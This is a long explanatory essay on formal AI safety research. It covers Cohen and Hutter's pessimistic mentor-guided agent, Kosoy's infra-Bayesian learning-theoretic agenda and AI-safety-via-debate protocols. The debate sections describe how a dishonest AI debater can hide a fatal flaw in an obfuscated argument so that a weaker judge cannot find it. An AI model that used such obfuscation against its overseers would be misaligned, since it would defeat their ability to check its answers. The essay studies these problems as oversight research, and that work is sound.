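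An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human, who can choose an action on its behalf. The agent is more likely to let the mentor choose when it estimates the mentor could earn much more reward than the agent would in its own worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero.

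The safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. The true description of the world has a pessimistic version, which makes exactly the same predictions until some catastrophe occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Observations can't distinguish the two before the catastrophe happens, so if β is high enough, the pessimistic version stays among the hypotheses that the agent considers. Any action that would immediately cause the catastrophe therefore has a worst-case reward of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor, without needing to be told what the catastrophe is.

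Let w be the probability that the agent initially gives the true hypothesis, and let c be the twin's probability as a fraction of w. According to the paper, the chance that the agent will ever be the first to cause the event, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most (1 − β)/(c × w). Suppose w is one half, perhaps because the agent first watched the mentor for a long time, and c is one thousandth. This bound is then 1% or less only if β is at least 0.999995.

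The value of c depends on how complicated the catastrophe is. If the agent weights hypotheses by program length, as AIXI does, a twin whose program is 10 bits longer has a c of about one thousandth. With 100 extra bits, roughly a dozen characters of text, c drops below 10⁻³⁰. A program that could recognise the end of humanity would surely need more than that, so the β that guarantees safety would be extremely close to 1. Cohen suspected that much lower values would be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that.

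The main assumption is that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter can make this seem harmless by including every hypothesis a computer could in principle simulate, but then nobody can run the agent. They also assume that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some small positive amount, and that its hypotheses include the gloomy twins. This second assumption limits how much computation can be needed to recognise the event. The performance results hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long that is.

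A commenter on Cohen's complaint wanted more formal research and liked his work, but disputed how he summarized it. The commenter said the theorem applies only if someone can build such an agent, make sure that its hypotheses include the right one, and supply a human who knows the truth about the world. The commenter saw this as a typical fault of theory written for referees, in which authors make assumptions that keep the mathematics manageable but lose most of the relevance.

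Cohen was right to reject the commenter's point about the human, because Cohen and Hutter assume only that the mentor follows one of a very large set of possible policies. He said the mentor could be a two-year-old or a corpse, though it would then be less impressive for the agent to do as well as the mentor. The commenter then objected that the system is only as safe as its mentor. That is true of the first safety theorem, because the mentor might cause the catastrophe. Cohen answered that he had relied on a different result, which shows that the catastrophe would not be useful to the agent, whatever the mentor does. He didn't deny that the agent is impossible to run, but he said computer scientists spend their careers making intractable algorithms tractable, and he asked why nobody was discussing whether that could be done here. Another reader added that most safety work depends on equally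 strong assumptions without stating them.

The theorem is therefore correct and on the right subject, and Cohen's one-sentence version of it was fair if readers noticed the words "certain agent". Readers didn't necessarily neglect it, because Cohen had given them some reason to move on. When he announced the result in February 2020, in an Alignment Forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), he wrote that the agent was "definitely not tractable" and that practical approximations might lose the safety guarantee. He also couldn't tell whether an agent pessimistic enough to be safe would be very useful.

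The paper was also very hard to read. Cohen warned that people unfamiliar with the notation had needed two or three hours to read it, even without the proofs and appendices, and he quoted Hutter as saying "I was sweating blood". The one comment came from Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for a newsletter and admitted that he hadn't tried to understand the mathematics fully. Shah thought the paper was valuable, but repeated a doubt he attributed to Cohen, that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might always defer to its mentor and so be useless. Shah also reported the proof that the deferring dies away, but the proof sets no limit on how long that takes, so the practical worry remains.

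Not everyone ignored *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Another copy lists three later posts that link to it, including Shah's newsletter. Its score on the Alignment Forum had risen from 22 to 28 by September 2025. Cohen didn't compare that score with those of other technical posts from the same months, so it's hard to say whether it is low. The score also doesn't show how many people read the post.

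COLT's reviewers and the Alignment Forum's readers were probably using different standards. COLT reviewers judge whether a result is new, correct and significant as theory, and they will accept one about an agent that nobody can run. Many of the Forum's readers wanted to know whether a result would help with the systems that companies were building. A general dislike of theorems is an unlikely explanation, because when the Forum's founders surveyed their first users in 2018, theoretical research had the highest average rating of the kinds of post they asked about.

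Cohen concluded from the episode that funders and policymakers should rely on peer-reviewed work. He thought votes and comments on a forum were no substitute because commenters can't stop a post from appearing. In his view, if an author and a critic are still arguing six replies down, the post stays up and nobody reads the argument. He also thought outside reviewers could follow work on AI risk, since his own paper arguing that advanced AI could cause human extinction had passed peer review.

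His own example weakens the case a little. Peer review at COLT established that the proof was worth publishing, but not how much the result mattered for safety, and the public exchange with the commenter at least raised that question. His case is stronger for claims that become popular on the forums without anyone defending them at length. He gave the example of the claim that an AI trained only to imitate people would probably kill everyone. He knew of no peer-reviewed defence of it and thought it was false.

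### What the counts can show

At least two studies have measured the field's literature, but neither was designed to test whether theorems do better than essays. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), by Jan Kirchner and colleagues, collected alignment research from many sources and used a computer to group similar texts. It found that the field was growing rapidly, with several subfields developing in parallel. To save time, researchers shared ideas through many media, which made the field confusing for newcomers.

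*A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, its authors' summary of their own work, reports that the Alignment Forum and arXiv were the two largest separate sources of articles. The number published on the Forum grew quickly between 2012 and 2022. The number on arXiv seemed to be falling, which surprised the authors. They traced the fall to an error in how they had assembled the data and corrected it. Someone who saw only the first version might have concluded that alignment researchers were abandoning academic writing for the forums.

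Roytburg and Miller studied the gap between AI safety research and AI ethics research, which deals with present harms such as social bias. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. By keyword, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and only 609 covered both.

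Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written together. By their main measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. The separate figures for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%) are lower, probably because they also count links to the many authors who work on both. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

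The separation looks real, but their claim that contact between the fields depends on a small elite is weaker than it sounds. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes from one field to the other, but the figure is still 52.9% when the field labels are shuffled. Most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people write with many others, and would be there whatever the two groups were.

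The study classifies papers by subject, so it doesn't distinguish a theorem from an experiment on the same safety problem. It leaves out forum posts, journals and papers that appeared only on arXiv. It also couldn't have included Cohen and Hutter's paper, because COLT isn't among the twelve conferences it covers. It does report engineers' complaint that ethicists' recommendations, such as calls for justice or inclusivity, are hard to formalise and build into a system. If that complaint influences what reviewers accept, it would favour research whose aims are easy to write as an equation, but the co-authorship figures can't show whether this happens.

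Citation counts wouldn't settle the matter either. "Risks from Learned Optimization", which is informal, and "Logical Induction", which is full of proofs, are an obvious pair to compare, but they differ in too many other ways. The first is about neural networks, which thousands of researchers study, and the second is about uncertainty in mathematics, which few study. They came out three years apart in a fast-growing field, and their authors already had different readers. Indexes of academic papers also tend to miss the links that forum authors use to acknowledge one another.

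No published study appears to isolate the effect of formality on whether people accept, read or cite AI safety research. Isolating it would require comparing versions of the same idea that differ only in formality. Forum posts that later became papers come closest, but their authors chose the posts they thought most worth developing. The papers would also get more citations because Google Scholar lists them, regardless of how formal they were.

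## How has the norm shaped the learning-theoretic agenda?

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is evidence of how a preference for theorems affects which problems researchers choose, because she has published a numbered list of what she wants to prove. Citation counts can't show this effect. Kosoy works by the standards of learning theorists.

### What AIXI leaves out

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* starts from AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent that nobody can run, and lists what a theory of realistic agents still lacks. The obvious gap is computation. Theorists know fast learning methods for worlds with few possible states, but a world of only 30 objects, each in one of two conditions, has over a billion.

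Another gap is that AIXI does best on average over all the environments it considers, which doesn't guarantee that it does well in any particular one. Learning theorists want a guarantee for each environment in a class. Kosoy sees human abilities as a hint that such guarantees exist, since evolution selected people for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can also write code and design rockets.

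AIXI's goals are also defined only over what it observes. People can want fewer cases of malaria without ever seeing a patient, but AIXI has no natural way to represent such a goal. An agent that reasons like AIXI also gives itself a privileged place in the universe, because it looks for the simplest account of its own observations, whereas a physicist looks for the simplest laws of nature. A formula for the colours that reach one person's retina would be far more complicated than those laws, which may fit on a page.

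Finally, Kosoy wants to be able to tell which systems are agents and what their goals are. Any behaviour is ideal for a system whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way, so a theory has to exclude such trivial goals.

"Embedded Agency" explains several of these complaints informally. Kosoy wants to turn them into provable statements, which adds problems an essayist would have no reason to raise. She discusses two difficulties with guarantees that she attributes to how theorists define a guarantee, not to the agent.

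A trap is a mistake that an agent can't undo. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons. One gives it a reward of 1 at every step forever and the other gives it −1, but it doesn't know which is which. Its regret is how much less it earns than an agent that knew. If it presses the left button with probability p, its expected regret after T steps is 2pT if the left button is the bad one and 2(1 − p)T if the right one is. At least one of those is T or more, so no strategy guarantees that the expected regret per step shrinks as T grows. Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that every mistake is reversible, but some mistakes, such as jumping off a cliff, are not.

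### The password game

The other difficulty remains even when there are no traps. Suppose a terminal asks for a 20-digit binary password. The agent types one digit at a time and gets no reward until all 20 are right, and then it gets a reward of 1 per step for as long as it likes. If it gets the password wrong, it starts again.

One might hope that an agent can learn simple environments quickly. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the regret bound that would express this hope:

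Õ(K^α τ^β T^δ), where δ < 1

K is the length in bits of the shortest full description of the environment. The diameter, τ, is roughly the longest time an agent that knows the way would need to get from one situation to another. T is the number of steps; α, β and δ are fixed numbers; and Õ means "up to constant and logarithmic factors". Because δ is less than 1, the average loss per step would shrink towards zero as T grows. K belongs in the formula because it measures how much there is to learn, and Russo and Van Roy had proved a similar bound for a simpler problem.

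The password game looks easy on both measures. A description needs only the rules and the 20 digits, and an agent that knows the password gets in within 40 keystrokes, even if it must first finish a wrong attempt. So K and τ both grow roughly in proportion to the password's length.

But there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible passwords, and each failed attempt rules out only one. In 1,048,576 steps the agent can make about 52,000 attempts, which gives it a 5% chance of getting in. On average over the possible passwords, it loses at least 95% of what an informed agent would earn, or nearly a million units of reward.

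Suppose α and β are 1 and δ is 1/2. With K and τ at about 20, the formula gives 20 × 20 × 1,024, or about 410,000, which is less than half the real loss. The constants that Õ leaves out could account for that difference. But they would have to account for a factor of over 600 if the password has 40 digits and the agent gets 2^40 steps, and nearly 300,000 with 60 digits and 2^60 steps. For a password of n digits, the loss grows about as fast as 2^n, while the formula grows as n^(α+β) × 2^(δn), so for any δ below 1 the loss eventually exceeds the formula, whatever the constants.

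No other agent could do better, so the hoped-for bound is false. Kosoy considers what would follow if theorists accepted an extra factor of 2^K. For an environment that takes 100 bits to describe, that factor is about 10^30, so the guarantee would be too weak to be of much practical use.

It is obvious without a theorem that guessing a password takes a long time. This fact became a research problem because Kosoy wanted a guarantee based on simplicity, and the password example ruled out the natural one. The example is still worth knowing because people are easily tempted to say that a capable AI will quickly learn anything simple.

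Kosoy says people often ask her why a particular subproblem matters for alignment. She answers that every fundamental question about agents matters, because an AI that lacks some aspect of intelligent agency is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs, and an AI that has an aspect nobody understands is probably unaligned. Even if she is right, this doesn't help researchers decide what to study first, because it applies to every such question, so they can still begin with whatever they can prove.

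Provability isn't her only criterion. She gives low priority to deep learning theory, even though it has plenty of mathematics, because academics already study it heavily and a breakthrough might help people build more powerful AI.

### When the truth isn't among the hypotheses

Most of the agenda's published work has been on what learning theorists call nonrealizability, the problem that the truth about an agent's environment may not be among the hypotheses the agent considers. AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, used this problem to introduce an interview with Kosoy.

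It is hard to ensure that an agent's hypotheses include its true environment when that environment contains other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and he is simulating her, the calculation never ends. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a related obstacle. Two players might each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class, but a strategy that does well against the whole class may not belong to it. At least one player then faces an opponent that isn't among their hypotheses. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein got around this with agents that consult an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, but the agents all have to consult the same one, as if they had been designed to be compatible.

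Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the agent considers only two hypotheses, 50% and 65%, which it initially thinks are equally likely. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, an agent following ordinary probability theory believes that 65% is over two million times as likely as 50%. If offered a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1.70 on tails, it expects to gain about 0.06 per toss. It will keep betting, even though it actually loses 0.08 per toss on average.

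Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with such cases. In the simplest version, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. An example is the set of all distributions that give heads a probability between 50% and 65%. The agent values each option by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set for that option, and picks the option with the highest value. Here the worst case for a bet on heads is 50%, so the bet is worth −0.35 and the agent declines it.

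The agent can have several hypotheses of this kind, with ordinary probabilities for each, and it assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open. This caution still makes it decline some profitable bets. A bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1.20 on tails would earn 0.12 per toss on average with this coin, but the agent also declines that bet, because it would lose 0.10 per toss if the chance of heads were 50%.

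Statisticians and economists had used sets of probabilities long before. The difficult part is deciding how to use new information, as a well-known kind of puzzle shows. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. Ticket 1 wins if it is black or yellow, and ticket 2 wins if it is red or yellow. Ticket 1 wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportions, while ticket 2 may win with probability as low as 1/3, so a cautious agent takes ticket 1.

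Now the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it applies the usual rule to every possible urn, the chance of black may be as low as 0, while the chance of red is at least 1/3. It then wants to swap for ticket 2, the opposite of what it would have planned. An infra-Bayesian agent also counts what ticket 1 would have won if the ball had been yellow. Urns with fewer black balls have more yellow ones, so this amount exactly offsets the lower chance of black, and the agent keeps ticket 1. Kosoy notes that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described an equivalent rule in different mathematical language.

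### What the theorems promise

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) prove regret bounds for agents of this kind. In their setting, the agent repeatedly makes a decision and observes an outcome. Each hypothesis gives a convex set of possible outcome distributions for each decision. On each round, nature may pick any distribution that the true hypothesis allows, possibly in response to the agent's earlier decisions. One of their examples is a household robot that can predict furniture well but people only loosely.

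Their algorithm learns by running an imaginary prediction market, an idea they took partly from work on logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes a steady profit if that hypothesis is true and the market's predictions conflict with it. Another bettor profits when the market expects too much reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can hold more than that total, so none can profit steadily forever, and the predictions therefore can't stay badly wrong. If there are 1,000 hypotheses and each round adds at most 1 to the total error, there is a 99% chance that the total stays below about 12.2, however many rounds there are.

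One of the resulting theorems covers a task divided into T episodes of H steps, in a world with S states and A actions. It bounds the agent's total regret by Õ(√(H²S³AT)). The bound on average regret per episode therefore falls in proportion to 1/√T, so 100 times as many episodes cut it to a tenth, compared with about a fifth under the best earlier bound. With ten states, four actions and ten steps per episode, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem guarantees an average regret below 0.1 per episode after about 40 million episodes. This is a modest guarantee, since the total reward per episode is at most 1, although the agent may do much better than its worst case.

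The theorem also requires at least one of the agent's hypotheses to be true, in the sense that nature never does anything the hypothesis excludes. Appel and Kosoy have made the realizability assumption much weaker but haven't removed it. The theorem assumes that every episode begins in the same state, which sidesteps the problem of traps. Its bound depends on the number of states rather than the length of the description, so the password game isn't a counterexample, but the game has over a million states, which makes the bound enormous. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient either.

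Appel and Kosoy's definition of regret, which is just as important, compares the agent with the best result that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. In the coin example, an agent whose only true hypothesis is "between 50% and 65%" has zero regret if it turns down the profitable bet forever. If it also considered a narrower true hypothesis, such as "between 58% and 62%", it would eventually have to start accepting the bet. Theorists of learning against an adversary more often compare an agent with the best choice in hindsight. An agent can meet Appel and Kosoy's standard, but other researchers had already proved that in some of these worlds its regret by the hindsight standard must grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

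### From forum posts to papers

In 2020, Kosoy and Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in a long series of forum posts full of definitions and proofs. The posts were so dense that other people soon wrote guides to them. Adam Shimi's *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021) takes about 28 minutes to read. It scored 27 on the Alignment Forum and received no comments. The neighbouring guides in his series, which covered other subjects, had similar scores of 29 and 17, so this reception is only weak evidence that infra-Bayesianism itself put readers off. A later introduction, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, starts with nonrealizability and why it matters for alignment.

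By 2023 Kosoy thought that most of the agenda's written output was "technical, mathy" and left people confused about why anyone wanted the results. She kept having to explain the motivation in private conversations, and many people took infra-Bayesianism to be the whole agenda. She found, as MIRI researchers had with "Embedded Agency", that the theorems needed an essay to go with them, so she wrote *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a long overview with formulas but almost no proofs. In a later comment she still called it the best overview available.

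The forum version also drew mathematical criticism. Kosoy had conjectured, roughly, that an agent's behaviour can determine what it values. A reader asked what happens if the agent's values change slightly in a situation it never reaches. For example, a Go program that rates some bizarre position at −1.01 instead of −1 should still play the same winning strategy. Kosoy replied that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false", gave a simple counterexample and suggested repairs. The exchange took a few short comments, but the question would have been much harder to settle if she had written only that behaviour reveals values.

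Newer results have appeared as papers for learning theorists. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) was the first paper on infra-Bayesian "bandits", problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the outcome of its choice. In it, she thanks her advisor, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, for stressing the need for examples. In Appel and Kosoy's bound for the same problem, one factor grows in proportion to the number of dimensions rather than to its square, as it had before, so with ten dimensions it falls from 100 to 10.

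In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) studied a learner that can give several answers at once. Its prediction counts as correct if one of the answers is right and the true hypothesis allows all of them. She proved that for every class of hypotheses, the best possible number of mistakes in N rounds is constant, proportional to √N, or N, up to logarithmic factors.

The abstract of that paper mentions recommendation algorithms and lossless compression but not alignment. Appel and Kosoy's examples are the household robot, a self-driving car and an AI that invests in shares. Learning theorists can judge such papers without a view on AI risk, which probably makes review easier, but someone who came across only these papers would be unlikely to realise that they belonged to an alignment programme. Kosoy and Pathak explain the connection to alignment in their 2026 paper, which opens with the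 danger of a superintelligence that pursues the wrong goals. Its bibliography lists Kosoy's work in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025 and at COLT in 2026, so the agenda now has a record that academics recognise.

### Recruiting mathematicians

Nate Soares had complained that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to a programme doesn't help much. Kosoy disagreed about her own programme, because it has many well-defined problems that people can work on in parallel. ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, announced a prize for work on the agenda, and she hoped her 2023 overview would help the competitors. A prize suits a programme like this, since judges can check a proof more easily than they can decide whether an essay has made progress. In her later comment, she wrote that the agenda still had more problems ready to work on than competent researchers to work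 on them.

Preparing for them takes a lot of study. Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes eight textbooks on mathematics and theoretical computer science, seven more on the theory of AI, and a set of papers on reinforcement learning. She recommends only certain chapters of most of the books, and says she hasn't read all of them in full. The list also has two works on agent foundations, including "Embedded Agency". Kosoy uses the list with the people she supervises in MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers. Since then she has added video lectures, announced in October 2024, and in January 2026 she took applications for a mentorship at another programme, PIBBSS.

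This training also attracts people because it is mathematical. In 2023 a pure mathematician who had spent three and a half months on infra-Bayesianism, with Kosoy as mentor, published a long and mostly unfavourable assessment. He had chosen the subject because it was the part of alignment closest to his expertise, and had met others who had done the same. He came to think that all of them, including himself, were looking for problems to suit their skills. He thought Kosoy was an exception, because he believed she had started from questions she considered important and would have done programming or philosophy if she thought that more useful. His account suggests that a preference for theorems can influence who does the research as well as which problems they study.

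He had expected the long stretches of mathematics to contain solutions. He found many definitions and some conjectures, but very few results of the form "an infra-Bayesian agent provably has this good property, and AIXI doesn't". He thought the output was impressive for only two people working for a few years, but he saw little evidence that the framework was the right one. He advised newcomers to attack the same questions in their own way before learning it.

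He also doubted that studying ideal agents would help with real ones. Soares and Fallenstein had defended such work by comparing it with computer chess. He instead compared a future AI to Napoleon, who had goals and changed his mind in response to evidence. A better theory of ideal decision-making wouldn't have helped the British generals predict what Napoleon would do. This argument is persuasive about the first dangerous systems, if they turn out to be as untidy as people. It is a weaker objection to Kosoy's larger plan, which is to learn enough to build something more orderly, though he doubted that anyone would manage this in time.

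### A disagreement about values

His strongest objection was to infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's attempt to deal with unobserved values and the agent's privileged viewpoint together. Such an agent has beliefs about the whole universe, including which computations are running in it, and its values are about those computations. A person's thoughts count as a computation, so the agent can still value someone's happiness after it learns that people are made of atoms. Kosoy has based a proposed alignment method on this framework, Physicalist Superimitation, which is meant to learn what a user values and act on it.

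In the mathematics, no computation can have a value below zero, so the lowest value torture can have is zero. An agent that can get an ice cream, worth 1, by creating a region full of torture, worth 0, will therefore accept, because the total is 1.

Kosoy knew about the problem. She tentatively answered that the universe is probably finite, so space used for torture can't be used for worthwhile lives, which the agent would prefer. This explains why the agent might not create torture for a trivial gain. But if forced labour helped it reach more of the universe and create more happy lives there, it would not object to the suffering. The mathematician called physicalism a failed framework for this reason. Kosoy said her answers might be entirely wrong, and that at such an early stage, working out the mathematics would usually teach people more than philosophical argument.

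I think the critic had the stronger argument here. The formal work made the restriction precise, but recognising that it is unacceptable required an ordinary moral judgement. Further theorems will help only if they remove the restriction.

Another reader objected to how infra-Bayesianism handles Newcomb's problem, in which an accurate predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box average $990,000 and those who take both average $11,000. One version of infra-Bayesianism gives infinite value to impossible cases, such as a wrong prediction by a perfect predictor, so an agent that looks for the worst case ignores them. The reader thought this just built in the desired answer.

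Kosoy replied that a newer formulation doesn't need the trick, and that the reader had missed the main point, which was about learning. An ordinary learning agent can succeed at the original puzzle if it plays repeatedly, but it fails in some other games with predictors. She said an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches the best reward in those games, as long as the outcome doesn't depend on what the agent would do in situations that never occur. The reader expected a good learner to cope even when the outcome does depend on that, but Kosoy suspected that this could be proved impossible. The reader decided that their philosophical differences were too deep to justify studying the framework in detail.

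### The agenda in 2026

Kosoy's overview listed four next steps for infra-Bayesian learning, which makes it possible to check some of the progress since 2023. One was to extend the bandit results to full reinforcement learning, and Appel and Kosoy's episode theorem partly does this. Another was to find a general measure of how hard a class of hypotheses is to learn, and she later added a note that they had done even better. A third was to study how much computation the learning requires, which is the subject of her paper with Pathak.

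Kosoy and Pathak consider bandits in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the learner's choice to the average outcome. The learner knows which outcomes are possible but has to discover the equations. Their simplest algorithm repeats the same choice for a block of rounds, so that random noise averages out, and then checks whether the average fits what it has learned. If not, the algorithm expands its estimate of what can happen. Over a million rounds, the best block length is about 10,000. The remaining noise is then about 1/100, which reduces the total reward by roughly 10,000 units, and each block that leads to a correction loses at most about as much again. Few blocks lead to corrections, because the number of corrections grows only with the logarithm of the block length.

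A better version reduces regret from about T^(2/3) to about √T, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. It also runs in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for any of them would yield one for a huge range of other problems where none is known. They call their result "a small step" towards the efficient learners that alignment would need. The restrictions that make this version fast exclude most of what the household robot would have to learn.

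Other people have begun to build on the theory. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes what its 15 authors believe is the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. They say that existing work on infra-Bayesianism is mostly theoretical and that comparatively few people had tried to turn it into a concrete agent. The team came together through SPAR, another mentoring programme, and a workshop at a reinforcement-learning conference accepted the paper.

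In tests by Aryal and colleagues, the agent had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents, and it took only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. But a test of worst-case performance favours an agent designed to maximise its worst case, and Kosoy had said that ordinary learners can succeed at the original Newcomb problem. The test problems also have no changing states, so the agent never has to plan several steps ahead. Aryal and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers can now try the agent on problems its designers didn't choose.

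## How has it shaped other safety research?

Kosoy's programme began with definitions, and six years passed before anyone built an agent from them. Other safety researchers have moved between proof, argument and experiment much sooner. For example, complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, have worked on debate, a training method that people have also tested in experiments and used in a sketch of a full safety argument.

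### Two debaters and a weaker judge

People can train an AI by rewarding good answers only if they can tell which answers are good. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using a second AI to help them judge. Both systems see a question, each gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. For example, if one system, Alice, recommends a holiday in Alaska, the other, Bob, can say that Bali is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle that last point.

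Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question, but they also wanted to know how much a weak judge could achieve in principle. They replaced the human judge with a reasonably fast (polynomial-time) algorithm. Alone, this judge can solve only fairly easy problems. If one AI supplies a solution, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as a large sudoku.

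"AI safety via debate" proves that if two debaters play perfectly and take polynomially many turns, a suitable judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,026 prime numbers below 1,048,576, which is one too many. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 82,026, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. They then split that half and repeat the process. After 20 splits, Alice has made a false claim about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check the addition at each split and test that one number, without counting the primes.

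The proof takes two sentences because it relies on a textbook result, and computer scientists had studied similar contests since at least 1981. Irving and colleagues' new idea was to train AI systems through such contests. They called the complexity results "analogies only". They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels. When two debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. But this was an easy test, because a debater can't lie about the colour of a pixel.

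### A flaw that nobody can find

The next important finding came from debates between people, which Irving described to 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, in June 2026. Beth Barnes, whom he had hired at OpenAI, had people argue about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Her team found several ways to cheat and changed the rules to stop them, but then found one they couldn't stop.

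*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal mistake that is very hard to locate. The honest debater can say that something must be wrong, but the dishonest one can reply that anyone who knew of a mistake could point to it.

Primes are another example. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that she is wrong, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If he guesses, he will probably choose an interval where Alice is right.

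The 2018 theorem is still correct, because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, which would let Bob find the factors. The experiment revealed a serious problem that this assumption had hidden, and the theorem had given theorists no reason to look for it. As Irving said in the interview, it is easy to write down a theoretical model of the problem, and theorists could presumably have found it without any physics debates.

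They could avoid the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, gives rules of this kind, under which an honest debater can win without enormous computing power. A programmer following them would have to document every part of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance, which is often impractical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument can be short enough for an AI to check even when the version people could judge is too long for the AI to produce.

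### Letting the critic be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the critic no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach something a human can judge. Alice gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to the size of Bob's error.

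Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten smaller claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing, and obfuscation no longer helps her. If all ten claims are true and Alice knows it, she gains 0.1 every time.

The honest gain is small here because Alice's conclusion depends on all ten claims being true, so Bob can reject it while doubting each claim only slightly. If the claims were instead that ten separate studies found a drug effective, and Alice had concluded that most of them did, Bob could be sure she was wrong only if he doubted the claims by at least 50% on average. An honest Alice could then gain at least 0.5.

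Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability and measure it with a number, ρ. If each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. ρ is 10 for the argument that needs all ten claims and 2 for the ten studies that all agree. The number of debates needed to provide a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of times the debaters break a claim down. If they do this five times, the first argument needs 100,000 debates and the second needs 32, ignoring constants.

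Under the main theorem, an honest prover can guarantee a minimum reward if she can answer all the smaller questions and her argument is stable. A dishonest prover can't earn much more on average than her accuracy warrants, even with an unstable or obfuscated argument, because some estimator can stop her with only moderately more computing power. That extra computing power includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. The factor is 128 for two claims but nearly 11 billion for ten, so debaters would have to divide their arguments into only a few pieces at a time.

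The rules reject any argument that isn't stable. That makes them safer but less useful, since mathematical proofs usually depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical claims separately and use the new rules for questions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The first published proof was wrong. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, whereas the corrected version, dated July 2026, uses the overall probability of each smaller claim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error and are now co-authors.

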